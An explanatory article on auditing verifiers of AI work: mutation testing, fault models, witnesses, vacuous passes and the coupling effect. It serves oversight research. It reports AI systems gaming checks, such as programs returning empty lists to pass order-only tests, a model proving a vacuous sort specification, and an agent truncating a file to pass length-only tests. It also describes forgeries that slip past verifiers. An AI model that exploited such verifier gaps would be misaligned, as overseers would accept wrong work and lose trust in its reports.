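# Can checks on a verifier find faults its overseer did not think of?

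## What a check on a checker is, and what a fault model is

A verifier is any program, model or procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a suite of unit tests, an answer key with a rule for matching answers to it, a language model that grades essays, or a proof checker. Meta-verification means testing or auditing a verifier rather than the work it judges. It matters most when an overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, must decide whether to accept the work of a more capable AI system and cannot fully judge that work directly. The overseer then relies on the verifier's verdict, and has to find out whether the verifier is reliable.

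For a long time people wrote verifiers by hand. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models now write the test suites, answer keys, scoring rubrics and reward functions that define correctness for other systems. An overseer may well be using a verifier written by the system it is meant to judge. Verifiers written by people can also be faulty. The benchmark SWE-bench asks AI agents to repair real software and grades the repairs with unit tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the approved set still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

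### A verifier that checks only order

Suppose a capable model writes a fast program for sorting lists of integers, along with a verifier. The verifier rejects the program's output if any number is larger than the one after it, and accepts it otherwise. The overseer cannot follow the sorting program's code, so decides to test the verifier instead, using mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program or other artifact with a small, deliberate change. A check kills a mutant by rejecting it, and the mutant survives if the check accepts it.

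The overseer writes two mutants by hand. One swaps the first two numbers of the output and the other reverses the whole output. On the input [3, 1, 2] the correct answer is [1, 2, 3], and the mutants return [2, 1, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. The verifier rejects both. Its mutation score, the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones, is 2/2, or 100%. (An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no check should reject it. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in a simple insertion sort of integers gives one, since two equal integers look the same in either order.)

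A program that returns the empty list for every input would pass the verifier, because an empty list contains no number with a smaller one after it. The verifier would also accept [1, 1, 1].

Something very close to this has happened at least twice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computation, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolving variants of them, on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which concerns programs that come with machine-checked proofs, reports that a language model did the same with a formal requirement for sorting a list and removing its duplicates. Besides order, the specification required that a number be in the output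 exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the output. For an empty output, both sides of that condition are false for every number, so the condition holds, and the proof checker accepted the proof.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, uses the working label "vacuous pass" for such cases, in which the verifier accepts although the comparison it should have made was missing or had nothing to compare. Hill's verifier recomputes published figures from the data files behind them. An outside engineer replaced one file with the four characters "null" and declared a count of 9,999 where the true count was 3. The recomputation had no data to check, so it found no mismatch and passed.

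All these errors are false acceptances, that is, approvals of wrong work. A false rejection is the opposite error, a refusal of correct work, and the order-only verifier never commits it, because every correctly sorted list is in order. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities. Let r* be 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Then

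false-acceptance rate = P(r = 1 | r* = 0), and false-rejection rate = P(r = 0 | r* = 1).

Both rates depend on the answers being checked as well as on the verifier. If most wrong sorting programs leave numbers out of order, the order-only verifier has a false-acceptance rate near zero. Once the system that writes the programs starts writing ones that return an empty list, the rate rises to one, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured case in which a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing the answers grew stronger.

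### Fault models, specifications and witnesses

Both of the overseer's mutants put numbers in the wrong order. They reflect a fault model, which is the set of faults, written down or assumed, that the author of a check means it to catch. *Automatic Error Localization for Software using Deductive Verification* (2014) says that a fault model defines what can go wrong in a program. In *A Generic Fault Model for Quality Assurance*, Pretschner, Holling and colleagues (2013) define it more exactly as a transformation from correct programs to incorrect ones, a partition of the possible inputs, or both. Swapping and reversing are such transformations.

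The idea assumes that a program can be incorrect only in a limited fashion, as *A Theory of Fault-Based Testing* (1990) states. That assumption is reasonable in some fields. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives the example of memory chips, where the typical fault is a cell stuck at 0 or 1 because of a random fabrication error. Engineers understand the process that produces such faults, so they can list them. Design mistakes, in both chips and software, don't come from such a well-understood process, and the chapter warns that any inference from fault-based testing is only as good as the fault model. There seems to be no reason why the faults in a sorting program written by a capable AI system would be any easier to list.

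A specification, by contrast, states exactly what the work must satisfy, so any violation is a fault, whether or not anyone listed it. The specification for sorting has two clauses. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The order-only verifier checks only the first clause. In the vericoding case, the checker enforced the whole specification, but the specification itself was wrong because it didn't capture what people wanted.

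An overseer can settle a particular case with a witness, which is a concrete demonstration of a fault that the overseer can check. For example, the input [3, 1, 2] together with the output [] is a witness against the empty-list program, and nobody needs to read code to accept it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) define witnesses formally for coding tasks in *TestJack*. A test is a witness against a submission if it checks something the task requires, a known correct solution passes it, and the submission fails it. They searched for witnesses against 4,487 submissions that had already passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and found them against 1,545, or 34.4%. One submission closely resembles the empty-list program. The official tests compared only the lengths of two compressed files, and the agent shortened its own file by cutting off the end, which made it invalid as a compressed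 file. A language model decided which of the new tests reflected genuine requirements, so the exact percentage depends on that model's judgement, but anyone can rerun the tests.

### Imagined, recognisable and all faults

Three nested sets of faults follow from this. Imagined faults are those the overseer could list unaided: in the example, outputs with numbers out of order. Recognisable faults are those the overseer would accept as faults once shown a witness, imagined or not. The empty list belongs here, and so does a program that turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and loses a number on the way. The set of all faults is larger still. If the program sorted names in a language the overseer cannot read, it could break that language's alphabetical order in plain view, and no example of the output would convince the overseer that anything was amiss. (The nesting assumes that an overseer who can list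 a fault also knows it on sight.)

Chen and colleagues measured something similar to the gap between the faults an overseer can imagine and those it would recognise. They gave language models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and compared judging the words one at a time with writing out all the words that fit. On a score from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong inclusions and omissions, judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77 between models of 3 and 72 billion parameters, while listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 closed the gap almost entirely where a compact rule existed, but it did not improve at writing test suites for code. The models were listing acceptable answers, not faults, so the comparison with an overseer is an analogy. Another result fits the overseer's position rather well: models reviewing a finished list noticed planted wrong entries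 six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Similarly, an overseer rereading the two sorting mutants will find nothing wrong with either, and may not notice that other faults are missing.

### How the overseer's idea of error gets into the test

With mutants, the overseer's assumptions enter through the choice of changes. The overseer thought of sorting as a matter of order and so wrote changes to order, although a mechanical rule that deletes the statement writing each number to the output would have produced the empty list. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) shows how much the results depend on that choice. Abrich edited correct runs from two benchmarks for agents that operate everyday software. Where an edit left requested work missing or wrong, the verifiers caught all 168 cases in AppWorld and 84 of 93 in WorkArena, and the other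 9 turned out to be harmless. But when edits did the requested work and something extra, AppWorld's tests passed a payment request sent twice, and WorkArena's form verifier, called once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code and acknowledges that the contrast partly reflects the choice of where to look.

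Seeded errors are errors that the overseer plants in work that a verifier will check, to measure how often the verifier catches errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, planted 120 in otherwise correct solutions to test language models as judges. Half were single-digit slips, and half misstated a rule, criterion or formula. The catch rate for these two kinds of error applies to other kinds only if they are about as easy to notice.

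A reference checker is a second verifier whose verdicts the overseer treats as correct when testing the first. Whoever wrote the reference decides what counts as an error. For example, a reference for sorting that checks order and compares the lengths of input and output would show that an order-only verifier is wrong to accept an empty list, but would agree with it in accepting [1, 1, 1]. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write verifiers and scored them by their agreement with official ones. They first tested the official verifiers on work of known quality, such as a correct repair, an empty one, and the correct repair with one added line missing. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that their evidence for the reference's reliability came from a handful of mutants the researchers chose.

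### Finding, estimating and guaranteeing

Going beyond the overseer's fault model could mean finding a fault nobody listed. A single witness is enough for this. For example, the empty list shows that the order-only verifier is defective, but not how many other defects it has.

It could also mean that the method estimates how many unlisted faults remain, or how often they occur, without necessarily giving an example of one. Suppose the overseer draws 300 accepted outputs at random, compares each with its input by hand, and finds them all correct. If 1% or more of accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, without having listed any faults in advance. This bound covers only faults the overseer can recognise and only outputs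 from the same source as the sample, so it doesn't apply to a new version of the sorting program.

Or the method might guarantee that no unlisted faults remain. For sorting, this would take a proof that the verifier accepts an output only if both clauses of the specification hold, which no number of passed tests can provide. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers with generated cases, notes that a false-acceptance rate of zero in its evaluation applies to those cases, not to every possible answer. *EnvOS* (2026), on audits of agents that operate computers, likewise treats an evaluator as tested within stated bounds, not as certified correct in general.

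Success in one of these senses does not imply success in the others. A search can find dozens of unlisted faults without supporting an estimate of how many remain, and a proof can rule out every violation of a specification without producing a witness. Each method below therefore gets separate verdicts on finding, estimating and guaranteeing.

### The relocation thesis

The relocation thesis is the sceptical view that auditing a verifier doesn't help very much, because the audit inherits the auditor's blind spots and so only moves the gap in oversight. In the sorting example, the verifier accepts an empty list as the sorted version of any input because its author equated sorting with order. An audit also has an author and a fault model. If the auditor makes the same mistake, a mutation score of 100% shows that the auditor and the verifier's author share an idea of error, but is no evidence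 that the idea is right. An audit of the audit has the same problem.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives the thesis a formal basis in a theory of how people test AI models for abilities. An evaluator's perception sorts possible inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart, so anything it computes from what it perceives must be the same for every member of a class. For example, an evaluator that perceives only whether neighbouring numbers are in order cannot distinguish [] from [1, 2, 3], however it processes what it perceives. Mahran adds that a pass from an evaluator too coarse for its task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one, and that certifying an evaluator's limits would take a sharper evaluator, which has limits too. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) reaches a similar view by asking who supplies the specification, and argues that formal proof moves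 the blind spot from the answer to the statement of the theorem without removing it.

The thesis has some support in practice. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), nobody can observe a verifier's blind spot without a source of truth independent of that verifier, and tasks without clear answers lack such a source. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that when developers train a model on a verifier's verdicts, the information available in training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Auditing tools can also fail, and Hill counts seven occasions on which measuring tools built for the audit reported success while measuring nothing. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of independent checks on software by AI agents, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but a larger source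 of error was the harness that ran them, which silently failed every test of one common type.

However, Mahran's lemma does not establish the whole relocation thesis. The lemma limits an overseer to the distinctions the overseer can draw, and the overseer in the example can easily tell an empty list from a sorted one but did not think to look. The lemma therefore excludes only faults the overseer could not recognise, whereas the thesis excludes all faults the overseer did not imagine. These limits coincide only if nothing except the overseer's own imagination can bring a case to the overseer's attention. The faulty harness is evidence that something else can, because the fault was discovered when the AI system that had built the software rejected the harness's supposed counterexamples.

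The word "relocates" also doesn't specify whether the gap stays the same size. An overseer who switches from trusting an unreadable sorting program to trusting a two-clause specification now trusts something people can inspect. It is a separate dispute whether such moves ever reach a natural end, such as a proof checker small enough to read. Mahran's own theory allows for progress without reaching an end, because a group of observers improves whenever it gains one that can tell apart two cases all the others confuse.

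## Mutation testing of a verifier

The overseer in the sorting example wrote both mutants by hand. Software engineers usually generate them with a tool that applies mutation operators wherever they fit. A mutation operator is a mechanical rule for changing a program, such as "delete a statement" or "replace > with ≥". These rules don't refer to sorting, so the mutants need not match anyone's idea of a sorting error.

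An overseer can test a verifier by mutating the work it checks and seeing whether it rejects the altered versions. The overseer can also test the verifier's own tests by deleting the verifier's grounds for refusing work, one at a time, and seeing whether any of them fail. This also shows which grounds have ever been seen to cause a refusal.

### Changing the work

The overseer needs a piece of correct work to start from, but it need not be the work under judgement. The capable model's fast sorting program may be unreadable, yet any correct sorting program will do for testing a verifier of sorted lists. Insertion sort is short enough to read:

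```
for i from 1 to n - 1:
    key = a[i]
    j = i - 1
    while j >= 0 and a[j] > key:
        a[j+1] = a[j]
        j = j - 1
    a[j+1] = key
```

Here a[0] is the first number in the list and n is the list's length. The program takes each number in turn as the key, moves every larger number before it one place to the right, and writes the key into the gap.

A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, with one change in each. It discards the mutants that do not run, runs the rest on some test inputs, and passes their outputs to the verifier. The verifier kills a mutant if it rejects at least one of that mutant's outputs. Someone then examines the mutants that survive.

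Suppose the tool deletes the last line. On the input [3, 1, 2], the mutant first takes 1 as its key and moves the 3 one place to the right, which gives [3, 3, 2]. The original program would then write the 1 into first place, but the mutant skips this step and takes 2 as its next key. It moves both 3s one place to the right, which gives [3, 3, 3], and stops without writing the 2 back. This list is in order, so the order-only verifier accepts it.

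Other inputs would not kill this mutant either. Whenever it fails to write a key back, a second copy of the next larger number stays in the gap, so the output is always in order. The overseer had not imagined that a sorting program could lose numbers, but can see that the 1 and the 2 are missing. The input and output together form a witness. A rule that deletes statements was enough to reveal that the verifier lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

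The table adds four more mutants of the same program and a second input.

| Change to insertion sort | Output for [3, 1, 2] | Output for [2, 3, 1] | Order-only verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the last line | [3, 3, 3] | [2, 2, 3] | accepts both |
| Delete the line that moves a number right | [1, 1, 2] | [1, 3, 1] | rejects [1, 3, 1] |
| Replace > with < | [3, 2, 1] | [3, 2, 1] | rejects both |
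| Start from i = 2 | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | rejects [3, 1, 2] |
| Replace > with ≥ | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | accepts both |

The verifier kills three of the five. Replacing > with ≥ gives an equivalent mutant, so it drops out of the calculation, and the mutation score is 3/4, or 75%. The two handwritten mutants gave the same verifier 100%. The score also depends on the test inputs. With [3, 1, 2] alone, the mutant that never moves a number to the right would have survived too, and the score would have been 50%. (That mutant counts as killed even though the verifier wrongly accepted its [1, 1, 2], so a kill can hide a false acceptance.)

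Equivalent mutants are a nuisance because no general method can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input. Finding an input on which they differ proves that they aren't equivalent, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are. A mutant that behaves differently may also still be correct. If the list held letters sorted by date, replacing > with ≥ would reverse the order of letters with the same date. The verifier would be right to accept that mutant unless somebody needs those letters to stay in their original order. A tool can list the surviving mutants, but someone has to decide which ones the verifier should have rejected. Mechanical operators can therefore reveal faults the overseer never imagined, as long as the overseer can recognise them.

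### What survivors have revealed

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies this procedure to programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification beside the code and a proof tool checks that the code satisfies it. If the proof still succeeds after a mutation, the specification may be too weak. In the paper's opening example, which is close to the sorting case, a program should return the numbers that occur in both of two lists. Deleting one conditional block makes it return an empty list every time, but the proof still succeeds because the specification requires every returned number to be in both lists and doesn't require the program to return every such number.

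Amaral and colleagues took 40 mutation operators partly from tools for other languages and partly from 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects. The bug fixes are useful because they record mistakes programmers made, not just those researchers could think of. The study covered 794 programs and 118,458 pairs of an original and a mutant. Most of the labour went into reading surviving mutants by hand. The researchers read 284 and identified five weak specifications, or about one for every 57 survivors.

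Similar results exist for verifiers that inspect code without proving anything. Hill describes a 2022 experiment in which Ami and colleagues planted 20,303 mutated misuses of cryptography in real software and ran nine detection tools on it. They found 19 undocumented flaws in the tools. One tool flagged the obsolete cipher "DES" but missed it when it was written "des". People designed the mutation operators specifically for cryptography, so this method relied more on their knowledge than deleting statements does, but the flaws were still new to them.

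*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to screen specifications. Its benchmark attaches formal specifications and proofs to repairs of real software, including the 500 approved tasks of SWE-bench. For each repair, a tool created mutants by changing one operator at a time in a correct version written in the proof system's language. The specification passed the screen only if the proof system rejected at least 80% of these mutants. Across the benchmark and an extension to harder tasks, the proof systems rejected 25,163 of 25,457 mutants and accepted 211. The other 83, all from one of the three systems, appear in neither count.

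They had a good reason not to demand a rejection rate of 100%. A mutant may change a value that the specification deliberately leaves free, and a specification strict enough to reject it would permit only one way of writing the repair. The rate of almost 99% covers single-operator changes to code the specification already describes, not all faults. It would carry over to other faults only given something like the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Without that hypothesis, the rate can't be used to estimate how many unlisted faults remain.

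For finding faults, a few survivors can matter more than the score. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes checkers that AI agents wrote to test the answers of automated solvers. For example, a solver may report that no attack on a system exists, and a checker examines the solver's proof. The agents also proved the checkers sound, and the program verifier Verus checked those proofs. A mutation tool then made 500 altered versions of verified code from the checkers and some example programs. Eight did not compile, and Verus rejected 396 of the other 492, or 80.5%.

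An AI agent classified all 96 survivors:

| What the surviving mutants changed | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker rejects more than before, which the specification allows | 32 |
| Code that reads untrusted proofs, whose results the checker tests anyway | 25 |
| Example functions with no requirement on their results, or one the mutant still met | 19 |
| Nothing observable (equivalent mutants) | 10 |
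| Initial values that the specification leaves open | 5 |
| Code that reports the verdict | 5 |

Leaving out the ten equivalent mutants raises the score only from 80.5% to 82.2%. The last row of the table matters much more, because the proofs covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed it. A mutant could therefore reject a solver's proof and still print that it was verified. Six handwritten mutants of the same code also survived. The agents then extended the proofs to cover the choice of verdict, and Verus rejected all 23 mutants that targeted it. The classification of the ten mutants as equivalent is less certain, because the agent reasoned from the code and ran a comparison on only six of them.

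Philipp also reports a weaker spot in a program that translates input for the checkers. It had no proof and only one implementation, and 15 of 18 mutants aimed at it survived the agents' own tests. Three of the 15 could have led a checker to accept something false, for instance by reading "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to kill all 18.

Researchers can also mutate work other than programs. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) mutated office workflows for agents that operate computers. They joined short tasks into longer ones, so that a date or an amount found in one task fed into the next, and recorded the correct value at every step. A tool then replaced one value with a wrong one, for example by shifting a date by a day or leaving a fee out of a total, and ran the rest of the workflow.

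In 17,857 such runs, the workflows' verifiers caught 5,534 mutations. Comparing the final outputs and stored data with the correct ones caught another 6,394, and neither method caught the remaining 5,929. Many of those 5,929 may have been harmless, much like equivalent mutants, because the comparison found no difference in the result, so they should not all be counted as false acceptances. The 6,394 are more troubling because the verifiers passed results that differed from the correct ones. Of all the mutations that either method caught, the verifiers caught 46%.

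The verifiers were even weaker at first. A language model had written them, and most checked whether the values in a run agreed with each other. A wrong date passes that check if the agent uses it consistently. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced many of the computed values in the checks with the recorded correct ones before the mutation test. With neither this step nor the final comparison, the verifiers of a typical workflow caught none of its mutations, and only 3 of 417 workflows would have met the researchers' threshold of catching half.

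### Deleting the verifier's refusals

To mutate the verifier, the overseer first lists every place in its code where it can refuse a piece of work, then runs the verifier's tests on the unaltered code to confirm that they all pass. A tool then disables one refusal, runs the tests again, restores the refusal and moves on to the next. If a test fails, the tests have caught the change. If they all pass, the verifier could lose that refusal without the tests detecting it. The score is the number of disabled refusals the tests caught, divided by the number of refusals that some input could trigger.

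Mutation testing requires a verifier with identifiable refusals in readable code. A language model acting as a judge has none, so an overseer can only alter the judge's input. Hill cites Delcourt and colleagues, who altered 547 software diagrams and found that six configurations of model judges detected 82.4% of the changes overall.

Hill's own study, from August 2026, deleted refusals from the verifier of published figures described earlier. This verifier takes bundles of figures and data files, and its code contained 112 statements that record a reason for refusing a bundle. For each deletion, a tool ran the ordinary tests and checked that a valid bundle still passed and that 16 deliberately falsified ones still failed. These tests and checks did not detect 75 of the 112 deletions, which gives a score of 37/112, or 33%.

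The 16 falsified bundles were included to show that the verifier could refuse. On their own they caught 10 deletions, and they could never have caught more than 16, because each bundle can catch at most one. If a bundle triggers exactly one refusal, deleting that refusal lets the bundle through. If it triggers two, deleting either one leaves the other to block it, so the bundle catches neither deletion. A collection with one example for each attack its author has imagined therefore tests a smaller share of the refusals as the verifier grows.

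Hill had also found four forgeries by hand, after fixing the faults that an outside engineer had reported. One put a false total of 9,999 in quotation marks, which made it text, and the verifier didn't check it because it compared only numbers. Another capitalized the label "Critical" on some failed security tests. The verifier gave unknown labels a weight of zero, so a vulnerability score of 0.45 became 0. A third removed some identifying codes from a data file, and the verifier skipped the comparison when there was nothing to compare. Each of these three forgeries bypassed a refusal that was among the 75 survivors, so the mutation results did identify some of the places where the verifier had real faults.

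The fourth forgery deleted one of the bundle's own checks, which recomputed a figure from its data file. The verifier had no rule requiring a check for every data file. The mutation test only deletes refusals the verifier already has, so it could not have pointed to this fault.

Fixing the four faults didn't improve the score. The fixes added seven refusals, two of which the tests covered, and the tests still caught 37 of the original 112 deletions. Writing one test for each of the 75 refusals whose deletion had gone uncaught raised the score to 112/119. A later version reached 143/143, not counting three refusals that no bundle could trigger. Hill admits that most of this rise was bound to happen, since each test was written to catch one particular deletion.

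Even the verifier that scored a perfect 1.000 accepted a bundle in which a link to a file outside the bundle had replaced a data file. The outside engineer found this fault too.

These results all come from a single system. Hill wrote the verifier, its tests, the mutation tool and the paper, and the bundles came from Hill's own projects. The 33% figure therefore does not indicate how other verifiers would score. But the failure to detect the fourth fault would occur in any verifier, because it follows from the procedure.

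### Vacuous passes in the test itself

The forgery that removed the identifying codes produced another vacuous pass. Engineers who verify hardware have long known about this problem. The rule "every request eventually receives an answer" holds in any design that never produces a request. Hill quotes a report from IBM that about 20% of formulas in early verification runs were trivially true, and that each case pointed to a real problem. Deleting refusals is a reasonable way to look for vacuous passes, because a comparison that never takes place has usually never made a test fail.

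The mutation tool can have the same defect. Hill's measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing on seven occasions, and the most misleading result was a score of 119/119. Two tests were already failing before the tool changed anything, and the tool counted every failed test run as a caught deletion. On another occasion, all 16 falsified bundles appeared to fail, but the verifier had never started. Running the tests on the unaltered code exposes the first error, and checking that a valid bundle still passes exposes the second.

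It also helps to check why the verifier refused. On computers that altered line endings when downloading the project, Hill's verifier correctly refused all 20 falsified bundles in a later collection. But 14 of them no longer triggered the refusal they were meant to test, because the altered line endings had changed the files' checksums and the verifier stopped at the mismatch. A test that recorded only whether the verifier refused did not detect this problem.

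Even an accurate score can rise while the tests cover less. Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared function left fewer deletions to try and made the deletion of the combined refusal easy to catch. Hill later made the tool stop if the number of refusals changed unexpectedly. Philipp found a related gap by planting seven kinds of empty test, including one that compared a file with itself. The project's automatic controls accepted all seven until the agents added a check for them.

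### Checks that nobody wrote

The order-only verifier has one check, which rejects a list if any number is larger than the one after it. Deleting that check makes the verifier accept everything, and a test that expects it to reject [2, 1, 3] will then fail. The mutation score is 1/1, even though the original verifier accepts the empty list. Deleting existing checks cannot reveal that another check is missing. This is the main limit on mutating a verifier, and it is severe because authors are most likely to leave out the checks they did not think of.

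Mutating the work can reveal a missing check if the correct work contains something that meets the unwritten requirement and an operator happens to break it. The last line of insertion sort keeps the numbers in the list, so deleting it exposes a verifier that doesn't check that they are still there. The same applies to the identifying codes in Hill's bundles. A tool that deleted one field at a time from a valid bundle and then updated the checksums would have produced that forgery without anyone thinking of it. The fourth forgery was also a deletion from the bundle, so mutating bundles could plausibly have exposed the fault that mutating the verifier could not.

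Mutation testing is less useful when the work being mutated leaves out part of the task. Ma and colleagues had the model Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for software repairs from just the problem description and the existing code, and panels of AI auditors examined the results. On average, about 4% of the specifications accepted a wrong version of the functions they described. Far more, 42.5%, described too little of the behaviour the repair required. Because a tool cannot mutate missing code, a specification could reject every mutant of the functions it described and still leave the missing functions unchecked.

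Some requirements only forbid a behavior. A checker should not leak the files it reads, for example, and Philipp points out that a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would still satisfy its proof of correctness. Deleting a line from a correct checker would not create a leak, so a mutation operator would have to add the code that leaks. A few additions are mechanical. Repeating a step, for example, would produce the duplicate payment request that AppWorld's tests accepted in Abrich's study. But a leak is a more specific addition, and whoever writes that operator must already have leaks in mind, unless another source, such as a language model, supplies the mutants.

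Even a mutant that breaks an unwritten requirement is useful only if the overseer can see that it does. If the names were in a language the overseer cannot read, a mutant that swaps two letters in the alphabetical order might survive, and the overseer could not tell whether its output was wrong or followed another acceptable order.

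## Whether tests for listed faults also catch unlisted ones

Mutation operators make one small change at a time, so they amount to a list of simple faults, even if nobody wrote it by hand. The coupling effect is the classic reason to expect tests to catch faults outside that list. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that in many cases tests that uncover simple errors in a program also uncover "much more complex errors". If this holds for the tests of a verifier, tests that catch every simple mutant also protect against faults that neither the overseer nor the tool listed.

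The observation usually comes with a second assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that faulty programs differ from correct ones by only a few small changes. If so, a complicated fault is a combination of simple ones, and tests that catch each simple fault alone could miss the combination only if the simple faults hid one another.

A test that detects each of two faults alone can miss them when both are present, which testers call masking. Suppose a program finds the smallest number in a list by sorting the list in ascending order and returning the first number. One fault makes it sort in descending order, and another makes it return the third number. On the input [3, 1, 2], either fault alone makes the program return 3 instead of 1, so the test detects it. With both faults, the program sorts the list into [3, 2, 1] and returns the third number, 1, which is correct.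 The program is still faulty, because on [4, 3, 1, 2] it returns 2. The coupling effect amounts to the claim that masking is rare.

Early experiments supported the claim. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, tests that killed the single mutants of some Fortran programs also killed more than 22,000 selected mutants with several changes each. Jeff Offutt later ran similar experiments. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports that in this line of work, tests for single mutants killed up to 99% of all double mutants and 99% of a sample of triple mutants.

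Offutt distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the narrower one, tests that kill simple mutants also kill most complex mutants. In the general one, tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex faults of any kind. Experiments with combined mutants support only the narrower version, because even a mutant with three changes is made from the same list of operators.

### Why combined faults rarely cancel out

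Gopinath and colleagues explain the high rates with a counting argument. They split a program into two functions applied in turn, f(x) = h(g(x)), with one fault in each. If a test input i detects the fault in g, the faulty version, gₐ, passes a wrong value gₐ(i) to the second function. The fault in h masks the fault in g only if the faulty version of h happens to turn this wrong value into the right final output, h(g(i)).

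Suppose h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs. Each input can lead to any of the outputs, so there are nᵐ functions of this type. A function that masks the first fault must give one particular output for the input gₐ(i), but can do anything with the other m − 1 inputs, which leaves nᵐ⁻¹ functions. If all functions of the type are equally likely, then

P(masking) = nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n,

and the test detects the combined fault with probability 1 − 1/n. For a program that returns a 32-bit whole number, the chance of masking is about one in four billion.

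Verifiers are the worst case for this argument because most have only two outputs, accept and reject. With n = 2, the chance that a second fault in a verifier hides the first from a given test is one half. But if ten tests each detect the first fault and each pass a different wrong value to the second function, the chance that all ten miss the combination is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that programs stop on every input and have finitely many inputs and outputs. It also treats every possible function as an equally likely mistake. This is unrealistic because a slip in a sorting function rarely turns it into a function that shuffles. Gopinath and colleagues argue that realistic faults make masking even less likely. Given the wrong value, a slightly faulty h will usually return the same output as the correct h, and the test has already detected that output. They could not attach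 probabilities to this argument, so they ran experiments.

A more important assumption is that the two faults can be separated into two functions. For example, a line of code that exchanges the values of x and y can be changed in two places so that it leaves both values unchanged, and no pair of separately faulty functions has the same effect. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new elementary fault, outside their theory, and ask how a tester could know that the tests had caught all the elementary faults. Their theory implies that a fault the tests already detect will usually remain detectable when combined with other faults, but it doesn't imply anything about a fault that no test detects.

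For some narrow classes of fault, masking never happens at all. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) proved this for certain faults in logical formulas built from a restricted set of operators. (They use "fault coupling" to mean masking, which is nearly the reverse of the usual sense.)

To test the theory on real code, Gopinath and colleagues took 25 open-source projects and undid past changes one at a time. They kept the reversals that made one of the project's current tests fail, then combined these faults at random. Across 1,126 pairs, about 99.9% of the tests that detected a fault alone still detected the pair. In one large project, they combined up to 64 faults. On average, 220 tests detected one of the 64 faults separately, and all but three of those tests still failed when the faults were combined. The rate was much lower in one small set of pairs from a project called Beanutils, where the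 average number of failing tests dropped from 4.8 to 1.6.

These are strong results about masking, but the experiment could not show how many faults the tests missed from the start. The researchers discarded every change that no test detected, as their question required.

### How well mutants stand in for real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied the general version of the coupling effect using 357 real faults from five large Java programs. Developers had found and fixed each fault and had written at least one test that exposed it. The researchers ran the rest of the tests on mutants of the fixed program, then added the test that exposed the fault and checked whether it killed mutants that the other tests had missed. If it did, they counted the fault as coupled to those mutants.

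In the study, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant, but the coupling was often weak. When the added test did not reach any new lines of code, it killed two additional mutants on average, and none in 40% of these cases.

The researchers then examined the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant:

| Why no mutant matched the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| An existing operator was too weak, for example because it never deleted "return" statements | 25 |
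| A new operator could produce the fault, for example by leaving out a call that cleans up a piece of text | 7 |
| No obvious operator could produce the fault | 63 |

The last group contains 63 faults, just under 18% of the total. In 37 of them, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Seven others consisted of code that should not have been there, which a tool that only alters or deletes existing code cannot imitate. Another program tested whether u × v = 0 when it should have tested whether u = 0 or v = 0. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but on a computer the product of two non-zero numbers can come out as zero.

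In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues found a similar figure for a much larger and more varied collection of bugs at Google. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs in four programming languages and generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines that the later fixes affected. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, the tests that existed before the fix missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix caught. Google's mutation tool could have reported that mutant if it had been running when the bug entered the code.

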